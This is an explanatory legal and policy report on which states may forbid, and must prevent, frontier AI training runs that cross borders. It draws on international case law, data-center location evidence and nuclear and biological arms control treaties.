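# Territorial and nationality jurisdiction over frontier AI training that crosses borders

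## What may a state forbid at home and abroad, and what must it prevent?

Jurisdiction is a state's authority to make and enforce law. States claim it mainly on two grounds. Territorial jurisdiction covers people, companies and acts inside a state's borders, whatever their nationality. Nationality jurisdiction covers a state's own citizens and companies wherever they act. Both usually give authority to the same government, since most companies do most of their work at home. But a developer of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, can train its model on chips in another country, and the two governments may want different things.

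States would certainly want different things if one of them had promised not to develop frontier AI. No treaty yet contains such a promise, so its wording is open. Here, a "renouncing state" is one that has made this promise by treaty, and the promise bans training runs above an agreed size. A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Its size is the total number of arithmetic steps, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

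Suppose that Britain renounces training AI models above the limit, but a London laboratory owned by an American company, as Google DeepMind is, continues such training on chips in Britain. Suppose instead that the renouncing state has no foreign laboratories, but one of its own companies rents a cluster (a large group of chips that work together on one job) in a Gulf country that has renounced nothing, and trains its model there.

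The host state is the state on whose territory the training chips are located, and the home state is the state of the developer's nationality. Britain is the host state in the London case. In the Gulf case, the renouncing state is the home state, and the host state has made no promise. In each case, what the renouncing state may forbid, what it can stop, and what it must stop are separate questions, and their answers often differ.

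### Making law and enforcing it

The classic authority on how far a state's law reaches is a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* and the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* collided on the high seas near Mytilene. The collier sank and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities asked the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, and then arrested him. A criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court.

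France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law permitting it to try the case. Turkey replied that it could do so unless a rule forbade it. The Court agreed with Turkey, reasoning that states make international law by their own consent, so nobody should presume limits on their independence. It found no general ban on states applying their laws to people, property and acts outside their territory. States have wide discretion to do this, which specific prohibitions limit only in certain cases.

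The Court was much stricter about state action on foreign territory. Unless a custom or treaty allows it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of ...". Lawyers therefore distinguish the power to prescribe (to make law for a person or act) from the power to enforce (to inspect, seize, arrest or shut down). A state's laws can cover conduct abroad, but the state can enforce them there only if the other state consents. Many lawyers add a third power, that of courts to try cases. Turkey stayed within these limits when it applied its criminal law to a collision at sea, because its police arrested Demons only after he had arrived in a Turkish port.

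Israel ignored this limit in 1960, when its agents seized Adolf Eichmann, a chief organizer of the Holocaust, in Argentina and took him to Israel for trial. The Security Council asked Israel to make appropriate reparation, as the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of lawyers that drafts and codifies international law, recalled in an annex to its 2006 report. The gravity of Eichmann's crimes did not give Israel the right to arrest him in Argentina.

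In the London case, Britain holds both powers. It can pass a law against large training runs, and it can send inspectors to the data center and have the power cut. It can do this even though the owner is American, because territorial jurisdiction does not depend on nationality. In the Gulf case, the renouncing state can make it a crime for its company to train above the limit anywhere in the world. It can then fine the company at home, seize its assets there, and prosecute directors who live there or return. It may not send an inspector into the Gulf data center unless the host state agrees. The host could agree in advance by treaty, so an AI agreement might give the home state more reach than general law does.

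The Court's broad passages in 1927 about states' discretion went further than the case needed. The collision had its deadly effects on board a Turkish ship, which the Court treated like Turkish territory, and the Court noted that this alone could justify the prosecution. Later thinking has also moved some way toward the French position. The Commission's annex, which the publisher lists separately as the United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), would require any claim of jurisdiction abroad to rest on a recognized connection between the state and the person, property or situation. The annex is a proposal for future work and is not binding. A cautious government would still plan for the stricter view, and both cases meet it because territory and nationality are the two least disputed connections. Even the narrower theory of criminal law that the Court described in 1927 made an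 exception for a state's own nationals.

Other grounds would matter if a renouncing state also wanted to forbid foreign companies to train in foreign countries. Under the effects doctrine, a state applies its law to acts abroad that have consequences at home. Competition law relies heavily on this doctrine. Germany's statute, for example, covers restraints of competition that affect Germany, even if the companies acted elsewhere. The protective principle covers acts abroad that threaten the state itself, and the 1927 judgment mentions crimes against public safety as an example.

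A renouncing state might argue that a sufficiently dangerous model threatens it wherever the training takes place. This argument is an inference from the general principles and would probably meet resistance. The International Law Commission describes how governments have answered contested claims of this sort with diplomatic protests, refusals to recognize foreign judgments, and "blocking statutes", which are laws meant to counteract the foreign measure. Even if the state won the argument, it would gain only the power to prescribe rules and still could not enter the foreign data center to enforce them.

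### Which state a company belongs to

Nationality jurisdiction is harder to apply to a company than to a person with one nationality, because a company's founders, directors, shareholders and machines can all be in different countries. The usual starting point is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970). Barcelona Traction was a holding company incorporated in Toronto in 1911, whose subsidiaries produced and distributed electricity in Catalonia. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948. Belgium sued Spain over the losses because, by its count, Belgians held 88 percent of the shares.

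The International Court of Justice (1970) rejected the claim. When a state wrongs a company, the general rule is that only the company's national state may complain, and here that was Canada. Traditionally, a company's national state is the one under whose law it was incorporated and where it has its registered office. The Court acknowledged that some states will help a company only if it also has, for example, its head office or center of control on their territory, or if their nationals own a substantial share of it. But it found no single test of "genuine connection" that states generally accept. It added that Canada's connection was close in any event, because the company had kept its registered office, accounts and share registers there for decades and had held many of its board meetings there.

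Barcelona Traction had done business outside Canada from the start, and the International Court of Justice held that this in no way weakened its Canadian character. By the same reasoning, a developer that is incorporated in the renouncing state and has its registered office there keeps that state's nationality, even if it does all its training in the Gulf and every chip it uses is there.

The rule, however, concerned diplomatic protection, in which a state takes up its own national's complaint against another state. The Court was deciding who could sue Spain, not which governments may or must regulate a company. Governments have used other tests when it suited them. The Court noted in its judgment that wartime laws on enemy property looked past incorporation to the people behind a company, and sometimes reached companies with the nationality of the state that had passed the law. States could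 also write their own definition into an AI treaty. Without one, incorporation and registered office are the safest default, but they leave real room for dispute over a subsidiary such as Google DeepMind, which is a British company under American ownership.

### From permission to duty

Canada's part in the same affair shows that having jurisdiction does not by itself oblige a state to use it. Canada protested to Spain on the company's behalf for several years from 1948, then stopped for reasons it never fully disclosed. Belgium could not take its place. The International Court of Justice held that a state alone decides whether to protect its national, how far, and for how long. Canada still had the right to protect the company when it chose not to, and treating its silence as a gap in the law would "equate a right with an obligation".

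The law of jurisdiction determines what a state may regulate, but any obligation to regulate must come from a treaty or from a duty of due diligence, which is a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent an outcome. The judgment in the *Lotus* case, for instance, left Turkey free to prosecute Demons but did not require it to. Most of the hard questions about a renouncing state come from confusing what it may regulate with what it must. For example, proving that Britain could close the London laboratory does not prove that Britain breaks a promise by leaving it open.

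A state that promises not to develop frontier AI does not necessarily break that promise when one of its companies develops it, because international law does not normally treat a company's acts as acts of its state. The International Law Commission's *State responsibility* (2001), which contains its articles on the subject with a commentary, says that the conduct of everyone linked to a state by nationality, residence or incorporation could in theory be attributed to that state. The Commission rejects this approach because responsibility should follow from what the state does as an organization, and because private people act on their own account. The general rule therefore attributes to a state only the conduct of its own organs and of those who act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

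A state does not become responsible for everything a group or company does merely by funding or owning it. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice found that heavy American subsidies to the contra rebels did not turn everything the rebels did into American conduct. The United States would have been responsible for particular abuses only if it had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. State-owned companies also count as separate from the state. The commentary in *State responsibility* cites a tribunal that declined to hold Iran responsible when its national oil company took over private property, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure. In other cases, tribunals attributed a company's conduct to the state because the state had used its ownership to bring about a particular result.

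For AI, this suggests that a government does not count as having trained a model merely because it gave the developer tax relief or cheap electricity, but it does if it ordered the training run. If a sovereign fund holds a stake in the data center, the answer would depend on whether the government used that stake to get that particular run done.

A renouncing state could therefore keep a promise that "the state shall not train frontier models" while private companies trained them on its territory. That would defeat the promise's purpose, and courts interpret treaties in light of their purpose, so the other parties could argue that the promise covers private training too. They would be much safer if the treaty expressly covered private companies. A specific undertaking or guarantee overrides the attribution rules in the Commission's articles, so the parties are free to make a state responsible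 for more than the general rule requires.

Under due diligence, a state is responsible for what it did about a company's act, not for the act itself. The *State responsibility* commentary gives the example of a crowd of private people seizing an embassy. The state is not responsible for the seizure, but it is responsible if it failed to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it.

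In the best-known case, two British destroyers, *Saumarez* and *Volage*, struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in October 1946, with loss of life. Nobody ever proved who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) nevertheless held Albania responsible, because a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. Much of the argument was about whether Albania knew. The Court said that control over the waters was not enough to prove knowledge, but that Britain could rely on inference because an outsider can rarely get direct evidence from inside another state's territory. The Court's experts tested this on the coast and found that they could see and hear a blacked-out motor ship from a lookout post on a moonless night. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait at the time. The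 Court concluded that Albania must have noticed the minelaying, and that it had almost two hours to warn the ships but did nothing.

A host state could face the same kind of inference about a data center, up to a point. Its government would find it hard to deny knowing about a building that needs planning permission and as much power as a town. It is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are computing. A cluster that serves existing models to customers may look like one that is training a new model, so knowing about the data center would not prove that the state knew about the training run.

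In July 2025 the International Court of Justice set out the steps a state must take in more detail than earlier law had, in an advisory opinion on climate change. It traced the duty to prevent environmental harm from a 1941 arbitration over a smelter's fumes, through the Corfu Channel case, to its own later cases. It held that due diligence requires a state to use all the means at its disposal, including legislation, administrative procedures and a working system of enforcement, and that the rules must bind private operators as well as public ones. The standard is more demanding when harm is more likely or more serious, and when the state has greater resources. Several governments had argued that they could not answer for the emissions of private companies. The Court replied that the question of attributing private conduct does not arise, because a state that fails to regulate is answering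 for its own omission.

It is uncertain whether any of this already obliges states to restrain AI developers. The climate opinion offers some support, because the Court applied the duty to a harm that no single actor causes and said that a state fails in its diligence if it disregards plausible signs of risk. But the opinion is about the environment, and the Court could draw on established climate science, whereas experts still disagree widely about how dangerous a given training run is. Unlike a minefield or a smelter, a run also need not hurt anyone by itself, since the harm would come later, from what people do with the model or what the model does. On balance, it would be hard to show today that a state breaches general international law merely by letting a company train a large model. The Corfu Channel principle becomes more useful once a treaty exists, because the other parties then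 have a right to see the renunciation kept.

Due diligence would also be an obvious standard to write into such a treaty, and it demands less of a state than a guarantee. Suppose the London developer tells the regulator that it is using its chips only to answer customers' queries, but secretly trains a model above the limit. If Britain has guaranteed that no such run will happen on its soil, it is in breach once the run passes the limit, however careful it was. If it has promised due diligence, a breach depends on how well it licensed and inspected developers, and how fast it acted once it had grounds for suspicion. It could not excuse itself by saying that Parliament had never given the regulator the necessary powers, because a state's own law is no defense to a breach of its international obligations. In the Gulf case, a home state bound to due diligence could be at fault for having no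 law on training abroad, or for failing to enforce one against a company whose directors and money were within its reach. It would not be at fault for failing to raid a data center it had no right to enter.

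## How are frontier labs and their data centers spread across countries?

The London and Gulf cases each involved only a host state and a home state. Real training runs often have ties to more states because several companies, each with its own nationality and premises, may contribute to one run. The table lists the ties that could matter to a renouncing state. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has a copy of them has the model.

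| Tie | What it covers | Authority it gives a state |
|---|---|---|
| Parent company | The company that owns the developer and controls its budget | Nationality jurisdiction over the parent |
| Subsidiary | A separate company in the group, which may employ the researchers or sign the contracts | Nationality jurisdiction over the subsidiary |
| Staff | The people who design, start and monitor the run | Territorial jurisdiction where they work, and nationality jurisdiction over citizens |
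| Data center operator | The company that runs the site or sells its computing power | Nationality jurisdiction over the operator, wherever the site is |
| Landowner | The owner of the land or building, who may be only a landlord | Territorial jurisdiction over the property, and nationality jurisdiction over a foreign landlord |
| Origin of the chips | The country whose companies designed or made them | Conditions on sale and use, through export controls |
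| Storage of the model | The computers that hold the finished weights | Territorial jurisdiction over those computers |

One company can account for several ties. Google designs its own chips, owns large data centers that use them and trains its own models. Other developers mostly rent their computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* that OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. All of these companies are American, so most of the ties are to the US government.

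A developer, the data center it uses and the data center's operator can each be tied to a different country. If a Chinese developer rents capacity at an American operator's data center in Malaysia, Malaysia has territorial jurisdiction over the site, China has nationality jurisdiction over the developer, and the United States has nationality jurisdiction over the operator.

### Who operates data centers outside the United States

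Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to count how often an operator gives a foreign government this kind of hold over sites outside the United States. In mid-2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign" computing projects, such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They searched by hand where the tool found nothing clear, and a person checked every entry. They found 775 projects, some only planned, in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or sold cloud services from it.

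American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, or 48 percent when projects are weighted by investment, because they tend to run the expensive sites. Among projects with a reported link to AI, American companies operated 27 percent by number and 56 percent by investment. Chinese companies had 5 percent of all investment, most of it inside China. Elsewhere, companies from the host country had only 11 percent.

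These figures are rough. They use investment as a proxy for computing power because few projects publish how many chips they have, but a dollar buys more computing power in some countries than in others, and large buyers get discounts. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced the campus near Abu Dhabi that now dominates discussion of the Gulf.

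The biggest gap in the data is that 53 percent of the projects, with 36 percent of the investment, have no identified operator. If American companies ran all of these, their share of investment would be 84 percent instead of 48. Richardson and colleagues suspect that the 48 percent figure is too low, partly because planned projects often have no announced operator yet. But it may not be, because they began with a list of 26 well-known operators, 22 of them American or Chinese, and so were probably more likely to miss a small local company than Microsoft or Huawei.

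They also estimated that the American government could claim jurisdiction over about 76 percent of the world's computing power, either because it is in the United States or because American companies operate it. They took an outside estimate that 54 percent is in the United States and added 48 percent of the remainder. The 76 percent figure is probably too high, because their sample includes few Chinese sites and American companies operate little in China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data center capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States, more than 24 in China and about 31 elsewhere. If the 48 percent applies only to the 31 gigawatts, the American total falls to about 64 percent. That is still a majority, though the capacity figures cover all data centers, not only those with AI chips.

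For a renouncing state, it matters more that the survey does not show which developer uses a site or whether anyone trains models there. A data center with a reported link to AI may only run finished models to answer users' requests, which a ban on large training runs would not affect. Finding out where training happens requires looking at particular developers and sites.

### Google DeepMind in London

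Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company, Google LLC of California, signed its agreement with Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on AI opportunities and security. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* gives a British government institute priority access to the laboratory's frontier models.

Britain's strongest tie to frontier AI is the staff who work there, at Google and other companies. In *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London*, Shehadi (2026) reported in April that Google's new headquarters at King's Cross would open in the summer. Anthropic planned offices for 800 employees in the same area, and OpenAI planned to double its London staff from 200.

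The evidence about chips suggests that they are mainly in the United States. *Google Bristow*, an entry in Epoch AI's directory of large data centers, describes a site in Virginia where Google owns the chips and Google DeepMind uses them. Epoch AI estimates that the site has as much computing power as 210,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip commonly used as a unit of comparison.

Epoch AI also lists DeepMind as a user of four other Google sites, but marks this as speculative. The sites are *Google Council Bluffs (East)* in Iowa, *Google Columbus* and *Google New Albany* in Ohio, and *Google Omaha* in Nebraska, and together they have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Even at Bristow, "use" could mean training, smaller experiments or running finished models, and the split between these is not public.

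Google is deliberately vague about where it trains its models. It trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, across several data centers. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, confirmed this to the trade publication DCD for its article *Training Gemini* but would not say how many. The locations are known for a much smaller model, which has 12 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Google DeepMind split its training across four American regions without fast dedicated connections between them, according to a post by the lab relayed in Blockchain News' *Google DeepMind Trains 12B Gemma Across 4 US Regions on Low Bandwidth*. The same method might one day let a frontier-sized run cross a border, but this run was far smaller and stayed in one country.

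Google has a data center in Britain, at Waltham Cross in Hertfordshire. When the site opened in September 2025, Google (2025) said that the data center would help meet demand for services such as Google Cloud, Search and Maps. That suggests the site runs software for customers, although a cloud data center can also do some training. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale*, a strategy paper by a London think tank, argues that Britain cannot and should not compete to train frontier models, because the competition is now among countries spending hundreds of billions of dollars on clusters.

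No public evidence places Google DeepMind's large training runs on chips in Britain. Google has not disclosed where they take place, so outsiders cannot rule Britain out, but the most likely location is the United States. The London case as first described, with both the developer and the chips in Britain, may therefore not match any real run. If Britain banned large runs on chips located there, the laboratory might not have to change anything. To affect its work, the ban would probably have to cover what people in London do with computers abroad.

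### The Gulf campuses

American developers have growing reasons to put chips in other countries. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, a September 2026 analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute, cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area. It also describes long waits for grid connections and transformers. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are offering themselves as alternative sites.

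The largest project is Stargate UAE. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* describes it as a one-gigawatt cluster inside a planned five-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI group, is building it, and the partners said in May 2025 that two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, would operate it. This differs from the Gulf case set out earlier because OpenAI's home state has renounced nothing. If the UAE renounced, it would be a renouncing host with a foreign developer on its territory.

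Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna, G42's data center company, has finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts of the campus and is now testing the equipment before normal service. Nagraj (2026) reported the completion on 8 December in *UAE–US AI Campus*.

It is not publicly known whether the campus will train frontier models or only run them. G42's chief executive has talked about exporting AI services, which sounds more like running models for customers. But 200 megawatts is close to the 238 megawatts that Epoch AI estimates for the computing equipment at Bristow, so even the first phase looks large enough for serious training. The same chips can do both, so a renouncing host could not rely on the campus's stated purpose to determine whether it trains frontier models.

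*The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report, based on six unnamed people, that the Emirates are redesigning the single Stargate campus as a network of smaller sites, some underground. Iranian missiles and drones had damaged two Amazon data centers in the country in March 2026, and Iran's armed forces later named Stargate as a target. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. The host state would stay the same because every site would still be in the Emirates, but inspectors would have more sites to visit, and some would be harder to enter.

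Saudi Arabia is further behind, and less is known about who uses its clusters. *Saudi Arabia's data center race* (Diaaeddine, 2026) counts more than 60 working data centers and reports that total capacity grew from 68 megawatts in 2021 to about 440 in 2025. The two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi will have nearly half as much capacity as all those sites combined.

The most prominent foreign-linked plan in Saudi Arabia is a 500-megawatt data center that Humain, a state-owned AI company, announced with Elon Musk's xAI in November 2025. Humain would be the landlord, and xAI, an American developer, would be the main user. The announcement does not show that anyone trains frontier models there. Saudi Arabia was also one of only five countries in the survey by Richardson and colleagues where both American and Chinese companies operated data centers.

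### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

The evidence that developers train advanced models outside their home state is strongest for Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but they can also use capacity they rent from others. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate that rented capacity abroad makes up 23 percent of China's total computing power in 2026. About two-thirds of the overseas demand goes to Southeast Asia.

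The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance increasingly train their most advanced models in data centers leased from non-Chinese operators based in Singapore and Malaysia (relayed in Tom's Hardware, *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*).

People in the industry told the Chinese business magazine Caijing the same thing for *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article on the risks of relying on Southeast Asian computing power. They said a common compromise is for Chinese companies to train models abroad, where they can get the best chips, and run the finished models in China, since that requires less powerful chips. The article also cites research showing that contracted data center capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts.

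A developer may get access to chips through several other companies, as in a cluster planned for Malaysia. The Manila Times' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, is working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia chips there. Aolani buys the servers from Aivres, which assembles them with Nvidia's chips, so ByteDance would use machines that it neither owns nor imported. Awesome Capital's *ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports* (2026) says that ByteDance plans to use the chips for AI research and development outside China and to meet growing demand, so the cluster may both train and run models.

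About 84 percent of Southeast Asian data centers are colocation sites, where a landlord provides the building and power for other companies' machines. Landlords do not disclose their tenants, so the share of the region's capacity that serves Chinese developers is uncertain. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63 percent.

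*US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times analysis that counted sites and reached a similar result. The analysis found that at least 29 of the 85 large data centers in those countries had Chinese part-owners or customers.

The label "China-linked" can cover very different ties. Garcia Herrero counts Bridge Data Centres as a China-linked owner, mainly because of its business with ByteDance. But Faisal reports that the American investment firm Bain Capital helped establish Bridge, and that its backers include American state pension funds. If China renounced frontier AI training, Bridge would matter because it leases data centre space to ByteDance, though Beijing could not regulate it as a Chinese company.

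These arrangements may soon change because the United States is introducing a rule that would require many data centers with American chips to get a license before serving Chinese companies. The rule should take full effect in February 2027. Chinese developers expected tighter limits, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported in November that they were hurrying to rent Nvidia capacity outside China.

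It can be hard to establish where even a famous model was trained. In July 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios said that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, which Caijing reports as a claim about training its Kimi K3 model. Three people confirmed to The Information that Moonshot trained the model on Nvidia chips, including the Blackwell generation that the US bars from China, but this does not confirm the country where the training took place.

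The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that Moonshot trained the model on a 20,000-chip cluster from Alibaba's cloud. The cluster's location is not public. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot used more than one site. Thailand may have hosted all, part or none of the run, so it is unclear whether it would have broken a promise not to host such training.

After training Kimi K3, Moonshot published the weights, and Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* notes that many other companies now run the model for their own customers. Because so many companies have copies, no state can control the model by seizing the computers that first stored it. A renouncing state that wanted to prevent such a model would have to act before or during the training run.

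## Must a renouncing state stop foreign firms from training on its territory?

If Thailand had renounced frontier AI, and Moonshot AI did train part of Kimi K3 there, whether Thailand broke its promise would depend on the exact wording. States have been renouncing nuclear and biological weapons for more than seventy years, in very different words. Applied to AI, some of those treaties would oblige Thailand to stop Moonshot, while others would bind only the Thai government and leave it free to allow the training.

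Much depends on whether a state promises "not to manufacture" something, "not to allow" it, or to "prohibit and prevent" it. It also matters which places the promise covers and whether it applies to companies or only to states.

### The state's own conduct under the NPT

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, and its other parties renounce nuclear weapons. Under Article II, each non-nuclear state undertakes not to receive nuclear weapons or control over them, not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and not to seek or receive help in making them (United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

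The state is the subject of each of these verbs. Article II does not require it to stop anyone else and does not mention territory. International law does not normally treat a company's acts as acts of the state. So if a foreign company built a bomb in a non-nuclear state without the government's help or direction, that alone would not put the state in breach of Article II as worded.

The Australian lawyer Dahlitz noted in *Extra-Territoriality and Weapons Proliferation*, an article from the early 1990s, that governments accused of letting private firms break arms control treaties had not defended themselves by saying the firms were private. They mostly declined to comment and expected nobody to sue, so their silence is weak evidence that they accepted responsibility.

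The UN Security Council later acted as if Article II left a gap. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required every state to pass and enforce laws against "non-state actors" making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council would have had less reason to do this if Article II already imposed that duty, although the resolution also applied to states outside the NPT and was aimed mainly at terrorism. The resolution might not cover a foreign company either, because it defines a non-state actor as one not acting under the lawful authority of any state. A company working with its home government's permission could claim to fall outside that definition.

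Article III of the NPT obliges non-nuclear states to accept safeguards, which are the inspections and accounting checks of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The safeguards apply to all uranium, plutonium and similar material in peaceful use within the state's territory, "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere", with no exception for foreign owners. A host state therefore needs enough legal authority over a foreign company to make it keep records and admit inspectors, even though Article II does not require the host to close the company down.

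If Britain renounced frontier AI in a treaty that copied both articles, inspectors could check every large cluster in Britain, whoever owned it. They might find a foreign company's training run above the limit, but Britain could still argue that the run was not its own.

### Five regional treaties

Groups of states have gone further than the NPT by declaring their regions free of nuclear weapons. Their treaties distinguish what a state may do itself from what it must stop others from doing.

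| Treaty | The state's own acts | Acts of others in its territory |
|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco (Latin America and the Caribbean, 1967) | Not to take part in, encourage or authorize manufacture or possession | "Prohibit and prevent" testing, use, manufacture and possession |
| Rarotonga (South Pacific, 1985) | Not to manufacture, acquire or possess, anywhere | "Prevent" stationing and testing |
| Bangkok (Southeast Asia, 1995) | Not to develop, manufacture or possess, anywhere | "Not to allow" any other state to develop, manufacture, possess, station or test |
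| Pelindaba (Africa, 1996) | Not to research, develop, manufacture or possess, anywhere | "Prohibit" stationing and testing |
| Semipalatinsk (Central Asia, 2006) | Not to research, develop, manufacture or possess, anywhere | "Not to allow" production, possession, stationing or use, or help with development by anyone |

Article 1 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco, in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaties* (2026), requires parties to prohibit the manufacture of nuclear weapons "by the Parties themselves", on behalf of others, "or in any other way". This duty makes more sense if it covers other people as well as the state, because a government has no need to prohibit its own acts. A government could still argue that "by the Parties themselves" limits the duty to state factories. Article 14 supports the wider reading, because it requires each party to report twice a year that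 no prohibited activity has occurred in its territory, which a government could not honestly do while a foreign company was building a bomb there.

Under the original inspection clause of the *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1967), a party could request an inspection if it suspected a banned activity in another party's territory, whoever was responsible. It could request one for suspected activity elsewhere only if that activity was on the other party's behalf. A later amendment left these special inspections to the IAEA, but the same distinction would suit an AI treaty well. A state would be accountable for large training runs on its territory, whoever carried them out, and for runs abroad only if they were for its government.

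*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood 2026) recounts that the Latin American states proposed the "prohibit and prevent" wording for the NPT, and that Mexico said the wording did not appear to contain any loophole. The United States and the Soviet Union left it out of the text they later agreed. That makes it hard to read such a duty into Article II, although the negotiators were arguing about weapons on allied soil, not private companies.

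The Rarotonga treaty bars a party from making a nuclear device anywhere and requires it to prevent others from stationing or testing one in its territory, but it contains no separate duty to prevent others from manufacturing one there. The drafters could easily have added that duty, since Article 7 obliges each party to prevent the dumping of radioactive waste "by anyone" in its territorial sea (Centre for International Law, *1985 South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty*, 1985).

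The definitions partly make up for this. They count a nuclear device even if it is "unassembled" or "partly assembled", and stationing includes storage and installation. A foreign bomb factory would therefore probably breach the stationing ban before it finished its first weapon. An AI treaty could do the same by covering partly trained models. Developers save copies of a model's weights during a run. If a host state had to keep such copies off its territory once the run passed the limit, it would in practice have to stop the run.

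The Treaty of Pelindaba has much the same gap for manufacture. Its ban on the state's own conduct also covers research, but its duties about other people's acts in the state's territory concern stationing and testing.

The Bangkok Treaty does cover development and manufacture by others, but only by "any other State". If Malaysia renounced frontier AI in the same words, it could not let the Chinese government train a large model in Johor, but that wording would not require it to stop ByteDance from doing so. The other parties could argue that a company acting on Beijing's instructions counts as China, but they would have to prove the instructions, which is difficult under the general rules on attribution.

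The Treaty of Semipalatinsk comes closest to what an AI treaty would need. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Central Asian Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone* (2006), each party promises not to allow the production of any nuclear weapon in its territory, and the clause is not limited to production by states. Each party also promises not to allow actions "by anyone" to assist or encourage a weapon's development. If the same terms applied to training runs, a host state could not excuse itself by saying that the developer was foreign or privately owned.

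Even if a host state has no duty to stop others, it may breach a ban on helping them. The British disarmament group Article 36 (2014) finds that the Bangkok treaty has a comprehensive ban on assistance and that the Rarotonga treaty has the weakest, covering only help with manufacture or acquisition. This slightly understates Rarotonga's ban, since Article 6 of that treaty also forbids helping any state to test. A government could breach either treaty's ban by providing land or equipment for the forbidden work.

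A ban on "authorizing" like Tlatelolco's would be awkward for a state that hosts data centers. If Britain licensed Google DeepMind to carry out a run above the limit, Britain would have authorized the run in the ordinary sense, even if American money paid for it. It is less clear whether granting planning permission for the building or contracting to supply its electricity would count as authorization. These help any data center to operate, and the government may have approved them years before anyone planned the run. A treaty that bans assistance should say whether ordinary public services count as assistance.

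### Biological weapons and the duty to legislate

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a clearer duty about private activity than the NPT. Under Article IV, which Dahlitz quotes, each party must take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development, production and possession of biological weapons. The duty applies within its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. (The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own article on national laws for people and companies.)

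A state's duty to prohibit an activity on its territory generally covers foreign firms operating there. Britain, for example, must apply its ban on biological weapons to a foreign drug company's laboratory in Britain. Its Biological Weapons Act 1974 does so with an offense that begins "No person shall", which applies equally to a British scientist and to the local staff of an American company. Parliament could write the same kind of law about training runs.

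"Jurisdiction" and "control" extend the duty to places outside the state's territory that it governs in law or in fact, such as a military base or an occupied area. They do not clearly cover everything its nationals do abroad. Dahlitz reports a claim that the negotiators rejected a socialist proposal to remove the territorial limits, reasoning that a state could not answer for unauthorized people in places it did not control. These limits do not affect the duty as it applies to a foreign company inside the country, where the host state clearly has authority.

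It is less clear whether a state is in breach if it tries to prevent a forbidden act and fails. Dahlitz thinks that most arms control treaties impose strict liability, so the act itself proves a breach unless some overwhelming outside event caused it. The International Court of Justice applied a less strict standard to the Genocide Convention in Bosnia's 2007 case against Serbia. It held that a state must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, and that failure alone is not a breach.

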